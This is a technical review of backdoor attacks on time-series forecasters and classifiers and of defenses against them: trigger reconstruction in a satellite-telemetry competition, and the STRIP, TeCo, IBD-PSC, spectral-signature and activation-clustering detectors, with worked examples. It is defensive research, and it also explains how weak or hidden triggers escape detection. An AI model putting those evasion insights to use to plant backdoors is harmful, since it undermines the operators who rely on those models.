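The organizers released their baseline, the adapted Neural Cleanse, after the first month. For a candidate trigger δ, it minimizes

loss = −1.5 × change + 2 × mismatch − 0.5 × size

The change is the absolute difference between the forecasts with and without δ in the input. The mismatch is the absolute difference between the triggered input and the model's forecast for it. The size is the square root of the sum of δ's squared values.

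Neural Cleanse penalizes larger triggers by adding their size to its loss, whereas the baseline rewards them by subtracting it. The penalty works in Neural Cleanse because an empty mask doesn't change any labels, so the search has to find a trigger that does, and the penalty then shrinks it. A forecaster has no label that must change. An empty trigger leaves the forecast unchanged, and because this telemetry repeats regularly, an ordinary forecast already looks much like the input. The mismatch between the two can therefore be fairly small without a trigger. The baseline's search also starts from an empty trigger, and a size penalty could easily keep it there.

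In Neural Cleanse, the smallest mask that works gives an estimate of the real trigger's size. The baseline loses this information because the size of its reconstructed trigger depends on where the two rewards balance the mismatch, and therefore on the weights the organizers chose by experiment. The mismatch term is also imprecise because it compares the forecast with the whole triggered input. That input includes ordinary telemetry, so the term partly measures how much the next few days of telemetry differ from the last few.

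Before the search, the baseline adds short spikes to each channel and drops those that don't respond. Afterward, it smooths the result. It reconstructed some triggers roughly, but its error was 0.150, only 13% lower than that of an all-zero answer.

### How the winner found the triggers

The winner was Ambros Marzetta, who competed as AmbrosM. The winning loss uses the model's response to a candidate, which is the forecast with the candidate minus the forecast without it:

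R(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X)

Here X is a stretch of clean telemetry and f is the suspect model. Subtracting the ordinary forecast removes the regular telemetry that blurs the baseline's mismatch term. The loss is

loss = − ‖R(δ)‖ ÷ (‖R(δ) − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001)

where the double bars again mean the length of a vector. A good candidate has a strong response, which makes the numerator large, and the response looks like the candidate, which makes the denominator small. An empty candidate has no response, so its loss is 0 ÷ 0.0001 = 0, the worst possible value. The division thus rules out empty triggers without rewarding large ones.

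The exponent of 1.3 even gives the winning method a mild preference for small triggers, as in Neural Cleanse, at least while the mismatch is large enough for the 0.0001 not to matter. If the model responded in exact proportion to its input, halving a candidate trigger would halve both the response and the mismatch. The numerator would fall by a factor of 2 but the denominator by a factor of about 2.5, which would improve the loss by 23%.

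A good loss is not much help if the search starts in the wrong place, so the search had several stages.

1. Try 35 simple shapes, such as steps, lines, oscillations and square waves, in different combinations of channels. Insert each at five positions in the input, starting at steps 180, 183, 186, 189 and 192, and keep the shape with the best average loss.
2. Make small changes of 16 kinds to that shape, such as scaling, shifting, tilting or squeezing it, and keep those that help.
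3. Refine the individual values by gradient descent, inserting the candidate at many random places in the clean telemetry.
4. Replace the candidate with the model's response to it, and repeat.
5. Set a channel to zero if all its values are below 0.005.

Marzetta's first stage probed the models with predefined patterns. Kotowski and colleagues had begun their own experiments the same way, but had dismissed the approach as naive because it assumes some knowledge of the trigger. Marzetta made that assumption openly, reasoning that people had designed the triggers and would have chosen simple, conspicuous shapes. The starting amplitude came from an example in the competition's documentation.

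The fourth stage, fixed-point iteration, needs no loss function. Each round replaces the candidate trigger with the model's response to it. If the model copies the true trigger T into its forecast, then R(T) is approximately T, so T is roughly a fixed point of R, meaning a value that R returns unchanged. When a candidate is close to T, the model's response may be even closer, because the model was trained to output T. If each round halved the error, for instance, a candidate that was 20% off would be 2.5% off after three rounds. If each round increased the error, the candidate would drift away from T. Zero is also a fixed point, since an empty trigger changes no model's forecast. The iteration therefore depends on the earlier stages to get close enough to T. Marzetta found that it improved some triggers a great deal, but that gradient descent was still necessary.

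### Errors, run times and hard cases

| Method | Error | Time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 | none |
| Organizers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Most-copied public notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Second place (ESA Sports) | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| Winner (AmbrosM) | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

The winner's reconstructions look very similar to the true triggers, with small errors at the edges and in some of the shapes. But only half the teams did better than an all-zero answer, and about a third beat the baseline, many of them by reusing the public notebook in the table.

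Longer run times didn't always produce better results. ESA Sports came close to the winner's error in about a thirteenth of the time. They evolved a population of 100 candidates over 50 generations and improved the best fifth of each generation by gradient descent. According to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, the two best teams both gained accuracy by testing each candidate at several positions in the input. All the top teams also set unaffected channels to zero, which matters a lot under this score because any noise left in an empty channel counts as error.

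Thirteen hours for 45 models is about 17 minutes per model, which is short enough for an operator who wants to check one updated model before using it on a spacecraft. If the operator didn't know the trigger's length, trying all 400 possible lengths at the same speed would take almost five days per model, although a sensible search would skip most of them.

Some triggers were much harder to reconstruct than others, including a Morlet wavelet (a burst of oscillation that swells and dies away) in a single channel. The top three teams all found its shape, but none centered it correctly, because the model responds almost as strongly to slightly shifted copies. The organizers anticipated this ambiguity and tried to leave out the worst cases, such as a short peak in the middle of an otherwise empty trigger. A defender would therefore encounter this ambiguity more often than the competitors did.

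The hardest trigger to reconstruct was a square wave with a large amplitude in two channels. The winner had the lowest error on it, 0.043, which was higher than the lowest error on any other trigger. ESA Sports got the timing of the wave right but rounded its corners so much that it looked like a sine wave. Shotte, the third-placed team, recovered the square shape but made its amplitude far too small, only 0.05 in most of its reconstructions.

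The designers included a random, rapidly switching trigger to test whether methods could find a pattern that no person would guess. The winner and Shotte both reproduced it accurately, which suggests that their searches can find patterns more complex than the simple shapes they start from. ESA Sports did worse, mainly because their last step was a smoothing filter. That filter helps with smooth triggers, but a defender doesn't know in advance which kind to expect.

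Model 37 was a control that the organizers had trained further on clean data, so it had no backdoor and the correct answer was all zeros. The top three teams all gave that answer. Marzetta stopped the optimization for this model, and ESA Sports set the trigger to zero by hand after their search repeatedly failed to converge. These results are encouraging, but one clean model can't establish how often a method would raise a false alarm, and a manual decision is hard to repeat on a thousand models. The competition rewarded accurate reconstruction and leaves open how well the same methods would separate clean models from backdoored ones.

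### What made the competition easier

The forecast copies the trigger, which helped reconstruction the most. The baseline's mismatch term, the winner's denominator and the whole fixed-point iteration depend on this. In a BackTime attack, the forecast doesn't copy the trigger, so the true trigger would score badly under the winner's loss, and repeatedly replacing the candidate with the response would lead toward the target's shape instead of the trigger's.

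The known length spared the teams another source of misalignment. They also benefited from an example trigger in the documentation, a simple sine wave, since one of the easiest triggers in the competition was an upside-down sine wave. Each team could submit three times a day to a public leaderboard, which scored 15 of the 45 models. The final ranking used the other 30, so teams couldn't win by fitting the leaderboard alone, but they could use it to learn which methods worked, which a real defender couldn't do.

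The clean reference model seems to have helped less. Nguyen and colleagues object that the competition assumes the defender has both clean data and a clean model of the same architecture. They are right about the data, since both top solutions insert their candidate triggers into clean telemetry, but neither team's loss function uses the clean model. The organizers had expected some teams to compare its weights with those of the poisoned models, and were surprised that all the top solutions worked from the suspect models' predictions. A defender without a clean model could therefore probably use the same methods, but might find it harder to judge whether a weak response is normal.

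The organizers recommend that future competitions use triggers from BackTime or BadTime, include several triggers per model, vary the delays and limit computing time. They describe their own competition as an initial step, with one attack scenario and relatively simple trigger shapes.

Another attempt at this problem is *TrojanScope* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), described in its subtitle as interpretable backdoor detection for forecasting. It was submitted to ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but withdrawn. Nguyen and colleagues group it with the satellite competition, as work on fixed triggers that needs a clean model and clean data. It is better treated as a sign of interest in the problem than as evidence that a method works.

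### IMS, a stand-in that may never have started

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test Neural Cleanse. Of the thirteen defenses they tested, only IMS searches for trigger-like patterns, and it doesn't give the defender a trigger to look at. IMS, which Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues introduced in *Backdoor mitigation via invertible pruning masks* (2025), learns a mask over the network's internal parts in two alternating steps. The inner step uses the reverse of the mask to find small input changes that could act like triggers. The outer step adjusts the mask to suppress the backdoor behavior while keeping clean predictions accurate.

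In the original version, the search depends on whether two predictions agree on a label. Forecasts almost never agree exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues defined a degree of agreement:

agreement = exp(−α · d)

where d is the mean squared difference between the two forecasts and α sets how strict the comparison is. Two identical forecasts have an agreement of 1, and the value falls toward 0 as they move apart.

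The average results look like a plain failure. Across the twelve combinations of dataset and attack, IMS has an FDER between 0.466 and 0.545, where 0.5 means no benefit. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to channel dilution. The results for individual models raise a more basic doubt. These are the errors on PEMS03 under the Random attack:

| Forecaster | Clean error, no defense | Clean error, IMS | Attack error, no defense | Attack error, IMS |
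|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEDformer | 16.286 | 16.286 | 14.959 | 14.953 |
| SimpleTM | 17.510 | 17.513 | 19.007 | 19.014 |
| TimesNet | 19.104 | 23.919 | 19.351 | 19.225 |
| Average | 17.634 | 19.239 | 17.772 | 17.731 |

On average, IMS made clean forecasts 9% worse and left the backdoor intact. It barely changed two of the three models. All of the increase in clean error came from TimesNet, where most of the other defenses that retrain or repair the model also raised the clean error considerably.

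The same thing happens in much of the study. In 19 of the 36 cases, IMS changes both the clean error and the attack error by less than 1%. In another seven, the clean error changes by less than 0.2% and the attack error by 1% to 6%, sometimes in the attacker's favor. On the Weather dataset, the clean error changes by at most about 0.1% for every attack and forecaster. If pruning had removed anything important from the networks, even the wrong parts, the errors should have changed more.

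IMS does change the model in the ten remaining cases. Seven are on TimesNet, with clean errors 13% to 38% higher than without a defense. The other three are on BackTime and include the method's two best results, both on FEDformer with an FDER of about 0.59. In these two, IMS raises the attack error by 26% on PEMS03 and by 21% on ETTm1, with little or no harm to clean forecasts. In the third case, on SimpleTM, clean forecasts improve by 4%, but triggered forecasts move closer to the attacker's target.

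So in most cases the optimization probably never made progress. Dilution is a poor explanation for this, because a search with diluted guidance should find a smeared trigger and prune the wrong parts of the network, which would still change its forecasts.

The adaptation could be responsible. If α is too large for the data, even ordinary differences between forecasts give an agreement near zero. The losses that Nguyen and colleagues built from this agreement then become almost flat, which leaves the search without a usable direction. The tuning may also have contributed. They limited the size of the input changes to 0.02, 0.2 or 1.0. If the larger limits damaged the model and they kept the best result, they would have kept a run that had almost no effect, because such a run scores 0.5.

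It would help to know how far the mask moved during training and whether the input changes affected the forecasts. Poisoning every channel would test the dilution explanation directly, since no clean channels would be left to dilute the signal. Nguyen and colleagues ran such an experiment on PEMS03, but only with PDB and their own defense.

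## Perturbing inputs and measuring how predictions vary

A defender running a trained model can check each input as it arrives, without first reconstructing the trigger. STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC do this by perturbing the input or the model and measuring how the prediction changes.

### How STRIP works

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the fact that a trigger works on almost any input, which makes it useful to an attacker. If a defender lays another digit over a clean picture of an 8, the classifier's prediction usually changes or becomes uncertain. But if the picture contains a trigger for class 7, the classifier keeps predicting 7 whichever digit is laid over it.

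For each incoming input, the defender makes N copies and blends each one with a different clean sample. The model then assigns every copy a probability yᵢ for each class i. The uncertainty of the prediction for copy n is its Shannon entropy, summed over all classes:

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

The input's score is the average over the copies:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) ÷ N

An entropy of 0 means the model is certain of one class. STRIP flags the input if H is at or below a chosen boundary.

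Suppose a two-class heartbeat classifier assigns probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 to the attacker's class for four blended copies of a triggered heartbeat. The entropies are 0.08, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.19, and their average, H, is 0.12. For four blended copies of a clean heartbeat, the probabilities of the more likely class might be 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The entropies are then 0.97, 0.47, 1.00 and 0.88, and H is 0.83.

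The defender sets the boundary using only clean inputs. They compute H for many of these, fit a bell curve to the results and choose an acceptable false-alarm rate. If clean heartbeats have an average H of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, a 1% false-alarm rate puts the boundary at 0.70 − 2.33 × 0.20 = 0.23. STRIP would then flag the first heartbeat and pass the second.

The bell curve only approximates the distribution of clean entropy scores. On MNIST, where clean digits had a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, a tolerance of 0.05% gives a negative boundary, but entropy cannot be negative. The group's later version of STRIP instead sets the boundary by sorting the clean scores. With 2,000 clean inputs and a tolerance of 1%, the boundary is the 20th lowest score.

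Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy. If a model assigned each copy to a different class with full confidence, H would be 0 and the input would look triggered.

Despite this, STRIP worked very well on images. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it missed 1.85% of MNIST digits with a small square trigger and none of the triggered images in CIFAR10 and GTSRB. It also caught a semi-transparent trigger that covered the whole picture, the kind of large trigger that Neural Cleanse tends to miss. Triggers that work only on certain classes are a harder case, and Gao and colleagues placed them outside the method's scope because the defender would need triggered examples to find a good boundary.

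### Evidence on audio and text

The same group then extended STRIP beyond images in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019), which tests the new version, STRIP-ViTA, on audio and text. The audio test is the closest thing to a test on sequence classifiers, because a sound recording is a time series with one channel.

The dataset consists of one-second recordings of the ten spoken digits, and the trigger is a burst of random noise. To perturb a recording, the defender adds another recording to it. With a convolutional network that takes the raw sound wave as input, STRIP-ViTA missed 5.30% of the triggered recordings at a 3% false-alarm rate. Excluding harmless recordings, in which the trigger failed to change the prediction, it missed 3.55%. It could detect triggers lasting from 0.3 to 1 second, at different positions in the recording.

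Adding two sentences together makes no sense, so for text the defender replaces 70% of the words with important words from other texts. In a test on movie reviews, the trigger was seven words at fixed positions in a 100-word review. On average, only about two of the seven remain in each perturbed copy, and all seven remain in roughly one copy out of 5,000. Yet STRIP-ViTA missed only 2.05% of the triggered reviews at a 3% false-alarm rate. The recurrent network in this test must therefore have responded to small parts of the trigger, which suggests that STRIP can work even when the trigger doesn't remain intact.

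For that result, Gao and colleagues had to draw the replacement words only from the class that the model had not predicted. The reviews have only two classes, positive and negative. If the defender blends a clean positive review with another positive one, the model stays confident and the clean review looks triggered. Without this restriction, STRIP-ViTA missed 10.3% of the triggered reviews. A defender who screens normal and abnormal heartbeats would face the same problem and could use the same solution.

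### Weak triggers and missing tests

In most of their tests, Gao and colleagues trained the attacks until they succeeded on more than 95% of triggered inputs. They acknowledge that STRIP detects strong attacks more easily than weak ones. Even a small drop in attack success may matter. STRIP missed 7.3% of triggered images at a 3% false-alarm rate on a public image classifier with an attack success rate of 97.4%. It missed none on the image models with a success rate of 100%, but the models also differed in other ways.

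*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this by deliberately lowering the attack's success rate, which makes the trigger fragile. As the perturbation gets stronger, the trigger soon stops working and the entropy rises to the level of clean inputs. More of the attacker's attempts fail, but an attacker who needs only one success may accept that.

Attacks on time-series classifiers are often weak even without any such effort, with success rates as low as 76% in the 2024 comparison by Jiang and colleagues. STRIP would probably also have trouble with TSBA because TSBA's triggers are faint and each fits only one series. When STRIP blends in a second series, it changes the readings far more than the trigger does, and the trigger no longer matches the mixture.

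STRIP does worse in tests by researchers proposing attacks than in tests by its designers, and each group had an interest in the results it reported. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) proposes a backdoor for malware classifiers that works only on malware the attacker has selected. STRIP's AUROC was below 0.486 on this attack, compared with 0.801 on a conventional trigger that works on any sample. Even the conventional trigger would have been hard to catch in practice, since STRIP missed 97% of triggered samples at a 3% false-alarm rate and about a third at 15%. *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning* (2024) also reports overlapping entropies for clean and triggered inputs.

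STRIP seems to have had little or no testing on heartbeats, brain signals, activity recordings or the UCR archive, a standard collection of time-series datasets. *Defenses*, the documentation for the backdoor research benchmark BackdoorMBTI, lists STRIP for audio, images and text but has no time-series category. Huang and colleagues tested their classifier attack mainly against fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and a form of fine-tuning rather than STRIP.

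Brain signals would be a good place to start testing perturbation-based detection. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) describes a pulse trigger that works even if the attacker doesn't know when a recording begins, which is close to the kind of trigger STRIP was designed for. Another EEG study, *Active Poisoning* (2024), perturbed the training data with noise, rescaling, frequency shifts and weakened channels. This generally had no significant effect on the backdoors, but the original poisoned samples also stayed in the training set. The study therefore didn't test whether a detector could recognize triggered inputs by perturbing them.

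### Blending forecasts

Forecasting models don't output class probabilities, so they have no entropy to measure. Nguyen and colleagues instead measured the normalized variance of the forecasts across the blended copies, averaged over all channels and forecast steps. They made 100 copies of each input, drawing the clean windows from a pool of 10,000, and tried mixing strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The pool is large for PEMS03, which has only about 15,700 training windows. A smaller pool might work just as well, since each input uses only 100 windows.

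The original measures entropy, the uncertainty within each prediction, whereas this version measures variance, how far apart the predictions are. A working trigger makes both small on a classifier, but it may not make the variance small on a forecaster, because BackTime's target starts from the last genuine reading before the trigger.

Suppose that reading is 200 vehicles and the defender adds half of a clean window to each copy. If the readings are around 100 in one clean window and around 300 in another, the two copies have levels of about 250 and 350. Even if the backdoor works perfectly in both, the forecasts have the same shape but are 100 vehicles apart. Without a trigger, the forecasts would also start near 250 and 350, about 100 apart. The variance is nearly the same with or without the trigger, so STRIP can't separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

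Subtracting each copy's recent level from its forecast before computing the variance might solve this. The two triggered forecasts above would then be identical, while clean forecasts would still differ in shape. Nguyen and colleagues don't describe such a step, so their results don't show whether it would improve STRIP.

After blending, the trigger still occupies the last four steps of the input, but the clean window's own rise or fall over those steps distorts the trigger's shape. BackTime's triggers stay close to the last genuine reading, so the distortion can be as large as the trigger. The unattacked channels weaken the signal further. Even if the variance dropped to zero in the attacked 30% of channels, a plain average over equally variable channels would fall by only 30%.

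### Corrupting inputs and scaling the network

TeCo, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, flags inputs whose predictions stay the same under some types of corruption but not others. This can reveal a backdoor because a trigger may, for example, still work after noise is added but not after the part of the input that contains it is removed.

For forecasters, Nguyen and colleagues used four corruptions, each at four levels of severity:

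- adding random noise
- cutting out 10% to 40% of the input, late in the window
- shuffling readings over stretches of one-sixth to one-half of the input
- replacing readings with moving averages over 3 to 9 steps

The score measures how much the resulting forecast changes vary across the four types of perturbation. With 12 input steps, the strongest cutout removes about five readings, enough to erase BackTime's whole trigger, while mild noise may leave it working. But clean forecasts also react unevenly, because the latest readings usually matter most and removing them disrupts a forecast more than adding a little noise does. A 9-step average also covers three-quarters of the input and flattens most real movements along with the trigger.

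IBD-PSC (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) perturbs the model instead of the input. Many networks have normalization layers, which standardize internal values and then multiply and shift them by learned amounts. IBD-PSC makes versions of the model with these amounts enlarged in the last few layers, and flags inputs whose predictions barely change across versions. Nguyen and colleagues tried scaling factors of 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 and chose the number of layers based on how much the scaling worsened forecasts on clean inputs.

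Such scaling can leave a classifier's label unchanged, because a model that is already certain of a class may only become more certain. A forecast has no fixed upper limit, so scaling can keep changing it. Suppose the last layers push an ordinary forecast 10 units away from a baseline and a triggered forecast 40 units away. If the scaling multiplies these movements by 1.5, the forecasts change by 5 and 20 units. The triggered forecast changes more, whereas IBD-PSC relies on triggered predictions changing less. Real forecasters are more complicated, but the example gives a reason to expect AUROC values below 0.5.

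### Detection scores

These are the AUROC values that Nguyen and colleagues report, averaged over the three forecasters:

| Dataset | Detector | Random | Manhattan | FreqBack-TSF | BackTime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | STRIP | 0.518 | 0.523 | 0.481 | 0.501 | 0.506 |
| PEMS03 | TeCo | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.431 | 0.478 | 0.509 |
| PEMS03 | IBD-PSC | 0.364 | 0.402 | 0.416 | 0.486 | 0.417 |
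| Weather | STRIP | 0.300 | 0.461 | 0.589 | 0.497 | 0.462 |
| Weather | TeCo | 0.581 | 0.458 | 0.466 | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Weather | IBD-PSC | 0.317 | 0.521 | 0.369 | 0.390 | 0.399 |
| ETTm1 | STRIP | 0.490 | 0.448 | 0.480 | 0.477 | 0.474 |
| ETTm1 | TeCo | 0.614 | 0.519 | 0.640 | 0.524 | 0.574 |
| ETTm1 | IBD-PSC | 0.378 | 0.464 | 0.497 | 0.486 | 0.456 |

TeCo is the best of the three on every dataset, but its highest average is only 0.574. STRIP is close to guessing in most cases, with 26 of its 36 results for individual forecasters between 0.45 and 0.55, including all twelve on PEMS03. The shifting levels would be expected to produce such results, but dilution or a fragile trigger could have the same effect.

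TeCo does better on some individual models, with an AUROC of 0.770 on SimpleTM under BackTime on Weather and 0.763 on TimesNet under FreqBack-TSF on ETTm1. On PEMS03, the highest AUROC of any detector is 0.680, which TeCo reaches on SimpleTM under Random. If clean and triggered scores follow bell curves of the same width, a detector with that AUROC catches only about 5% of triggered inputs at a 1% false-alarm rate. With one forecast every five minutes, that rate would produce about three false alarms a day.

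### When triggered inputs look safer than clean ones

STRIP's 0.300 on Weather under Random is more puzzling than a result near 0.5, because triggered inputs tended to have higher variance than clean ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. Its score is below 0.5 on all three forecasters, at 0.422 on FEDformer, 0.308 on SimpleTM and 0.171 on TimesNet. IBD-PSC scores below 0.5 in 25 of its 36 individual results. On Weather, its scores for SimpleTM are 0.047 under Random and 0.055 under FreqBack-TSF. Reversing the direction of the scoring would turn these into excellent results of about 0.95.

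The most extreme values are unlikely to be due to chance. If the scores came from 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs, random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, with a standard error of about 0.04. Overlapping windows would increase this error, but hardly enough to explain an AUROC of 0.047.

For STRIP, a trigger that survives the blending in only some of the copies could explain the reversal. Suppose the backdoor shifts the forecast by D in a share p of the copies. If this shift is independent of the other differences between copies, it adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance. With D = 40 and p = 0.5, it adds 400, which doubles the variance if the forecasts already have a standard deviation of 20. A trigger that works in every copy or in none adds nothing. Triggers that survive in only some copies would therefore push the AUROC below 0.5, and triggers that never survive would leave it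 near 0.5.

Plotting the 100 forecasts for each triggered input would test this explanation, because they should form two clusters if the trigger partly survives. If they do, a detector that looks for such clusters might work where STRIP fails.

A defender who knew that a detector's scores were reversed could flag the inputs it rates safest. But finding this out requires triggered inputs, which the defender doesn't have. They can't rely on a fixed rule either, because the direction of the scores depends on both the attack and the model. For SimpleTM on Weather, STRIP's AUROC is 0.308 under Random and 0.737 under FreqBack-TSF. Under Random on Weather, IBD-PSC's AUROC is 0.047 on SimpleTM but 0.573 on TimesNet, so a defender who reversed its scores after testing it on SimpleTM would make it worse on TimesNet.

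A defender who flags both unusually low and unusually high scores doesn't need to know which direction indicates a trigger. The defender can still set the boundaries from clean inputs alone, for example by flagging the lowest and highest 0.5% of their scores. If clean and triggered scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.047 means that their averages are about 2.4 standard deviations apart. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the two-sided test would then catch about 42% of triggered inputs, compared with 52% for a defender who knew the right direction. For STRIP on TimesNet, where the AUROC is 0.171, it would catch only about 11%. The test would also flag genuine but unfamiliar events, such as a storm unlike any in the clean data.

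### The cost of checking every forecast

The detectors also take time. On PEMS03, Nguyen and colleagues measured how long it takes to process 200 samples, averaged over the three forecasters:

| Detector | Time for 200 samples | Time per forecast | Compared with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 seconds | 0.012 seconds | 1× |
| IBD-PSC | 9.9 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 4× |
| TeCo | 38.4 seconds | 0.19 seconds | 15× |
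| STRIP | 278.3 seconds | 1.39 seconds | 111× |

Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that such delays make the detectors impractical for real-time forecasting is too strong for their own datasets. PEMS03 readings are five minutes apart, so a 1.4-second check of all the sensors at once takes less than 0.5% of the available time, and ETTm1 allows even longer. The objection is more convincing for a system that must forecast every second, or for a company that runs thousands of models on the same hardware.

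STRIP could probably be much faster. Its 111-fold slowdown is close to what running 100 extra forecasts one after another would cause, but a graphics processor can run many at once. In the original image tests, Gao and colleagues found that ten perturbed copies of each input were enough on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. Creating and classifying all ten took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for a single ordinary prediction.

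## Finding poisoned training samples in a model's activations

Screening live inputs does not remove the backdoor from the model. A defender who has the training data can instead try to delete the poisoned samples and retrain. Tampered readings are hard to spot in the raw data, so the methods below train a model on the suspect data and then examine its activations, the internal values it computes for each sample.

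Defenses that look for poisoned samples in a model's activations rely on the idea that a network can reach the same answer for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains that a genuine sample gets its label because of the features of its class, while a poisoned one gets it because of the trigger and still has the features of its original class. If an attacker adds a trigger to some images of 3s and relabels them as 7s, their activations in the last layers may therefore differ from those of real 7s.

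### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, treat the poisoned kind as outliers. The defender works through one class at a time:

1. Run every training sample with that label through the model and record its activations in a late layer as a vector r.
2. Compute the average vector r̄ and subtract it from each r.
3. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the results vary most. (This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centered sample per row.)
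4. Give each sample the score ((r − r̄) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores.

After doing this for every class, the defender trains a new model on the remaining data.

Suppose a class has eight genuine samples and two poisoned ones, and the layer has only two activations.

| Samples | Activations | Minus the average (3, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
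| 2 genuine | (3, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 genuine | (1, 2) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| 2 genuine | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 genuine | (2, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | (7, 2) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The two activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 4.4 and 0.4, so v points along the first. The poisoned samples get by far the highest scores.

The method works best when poison is rare within the class. If a share p of the class is poisoned and lies a distance D from the genuine samples, the class average is pD away from the genuine samples. The genuine samples then score about p²D², and the poisoned ones about (1 − p)²D². The poisoned samples score 81 times as high when p is 10%, but the two scores are equal when p reaches 50%.

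Tran and colleagues could often remove all the poisoned samples from image datasets. The retrained models misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of that of a model trained on clean data. However, the defender needs to know the poisoning rate to decide how many samples to remove, as Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*.

### Activation clustering

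Chen and colleagues split each class in two instead of ranking its samples. They reduce the activations of the last hidden layer to a few dimensions, because clustering works poorly in very high dimensions. Then they run k-means with k = 2, which assigns each sample to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its samples, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

k-means returns two clusters whether or not a class contains poison, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains. The defender therefore has to judge whether the split is suspicious. One sign is that one cluster is much smaller than the other. Another is a high silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members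 of the other cluster. Its silhouette is

(b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

and the score for the class is the average over its samples. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means the split is arbitrary.

In the example above, if the defender keeps only the first activation, the genuine samples have values of 1, 2 or 3 and the poisoned ones have 7, so k-means produces clusters of eight and two. For a genuine sample with value 3, a is 1.14 and b is 4, which gives a silhouette of 0.71. The average silhouette for the class is 0.86. This high average and the small size of the second cluster both suggest poisoning.

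### Natural subgroups and small classes

Many time-series classes contain natural subgroups. Heartbeats of one type may come from several patients, and people make the same gesture at different speeds.

Suppose four of the eight genuine samples come from a second patient, whose recordings raise the second activation by 6. The two poisoned samples now lie at (7, 5), between the two patients' samples on the second activation. That activation has a variance of 7.6 and the first still has 4.4, so v points along the second. The genuine samples score between 4 and 16, and the poisoned ones score 0. Spectral signatures would therefore delete genuine recordings and keep the poisoned samples.

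Results worse than chance also occur on real images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images have activations close to those of genuine ones. In each test, the defender knew which class contained the 100 poisoned images, and the defense flagged 135 images in that class. In most tests, none of the flagged images were poisoned. Picking 135 images at random from that class would have caught at least 15 poisoned ones on average.

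A defender can also score samples along additional directions, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) does. In the example with two patients, the second-best direction again gives the poisoned samples a score of 16. But the defender has to guess how many directions to check, and each additional direction makes more genuine samples look suspicious.

Subgroups also mislead activation clustering. If the class with two patients contains no poison, k-means separates the patients and the silhouette score is 0.83, almost the same as the poisoned class's 0.86. The equal cluster sizes would suggest to the defender that the class is clean, but this check would fail if one patient had supplied far fewer recordings. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a similar overlap on images, where many clean sets had higher silhouette scores than sets with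 triggered images, although these triggers exploited weaknesses that nobody had planted in the models.

Small classes cause two more problems. The version of UWave that Huang and colleagues used has 352 training samples for eight gestures, or 44 per class. Epilepsy has 55 per class and RacketSports about 60, while CIFAR10, a standard image dataset, has 5,000 per class.

The first problem is that a modest poisoning rate can make up a large share of the target class. Suppose an attacker takes 10% of UWave's training samples, all from the other seven classes, and relabels them as the target class. That class then has 44 genuine samples and 35 poisoned ones, so 44% of it is poisoned. By the formula above, the poisoned samples score only 1.6 times as high as the genuine ones. Activation clustering would find two clusters of similar size, which looks like a natural split.

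An attacker who poisons only a few samples creates the opposite problem, because a few samples may not determine the direction v. Suppose a layer has d activations that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of s. According to random matrix theory, the poison's direction emerges from the noise in n samples only if

p(1 − p)D² ÷ s² > √(d/n)

With p = 10% and D = 5s, the left side is 2.25. For a layer with 512 activations, the right side is 0.32 with 5,000 samples but 3.2 with 50. The same poison would therefore be detectable in a CIFAR10-sized class but not in a UWave-sized one. Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, which makes the condition easier to meet.

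### Little testing on sequence classifiers

These problems are mostly predictions, because few studies seem to have tested either method on sequence classifiers. The two studies by Jiang and colleagues test neither. Huang and colleagues tried three image defenses, but not these two, and wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, defenses for time-series classifiers remained unexplored. There are therefore very few results to report for the UCR archive, EEG, ECG or activity recognition.

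The closest evidence comes from text and code. Chen and colleagues applied activation clustering to movie reviews, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* cites earlier work in which spectral signatures detected simple triggers in code at high rates. But words and code tokens are discrete, so these results may not carry over to noisy time-series measurements.

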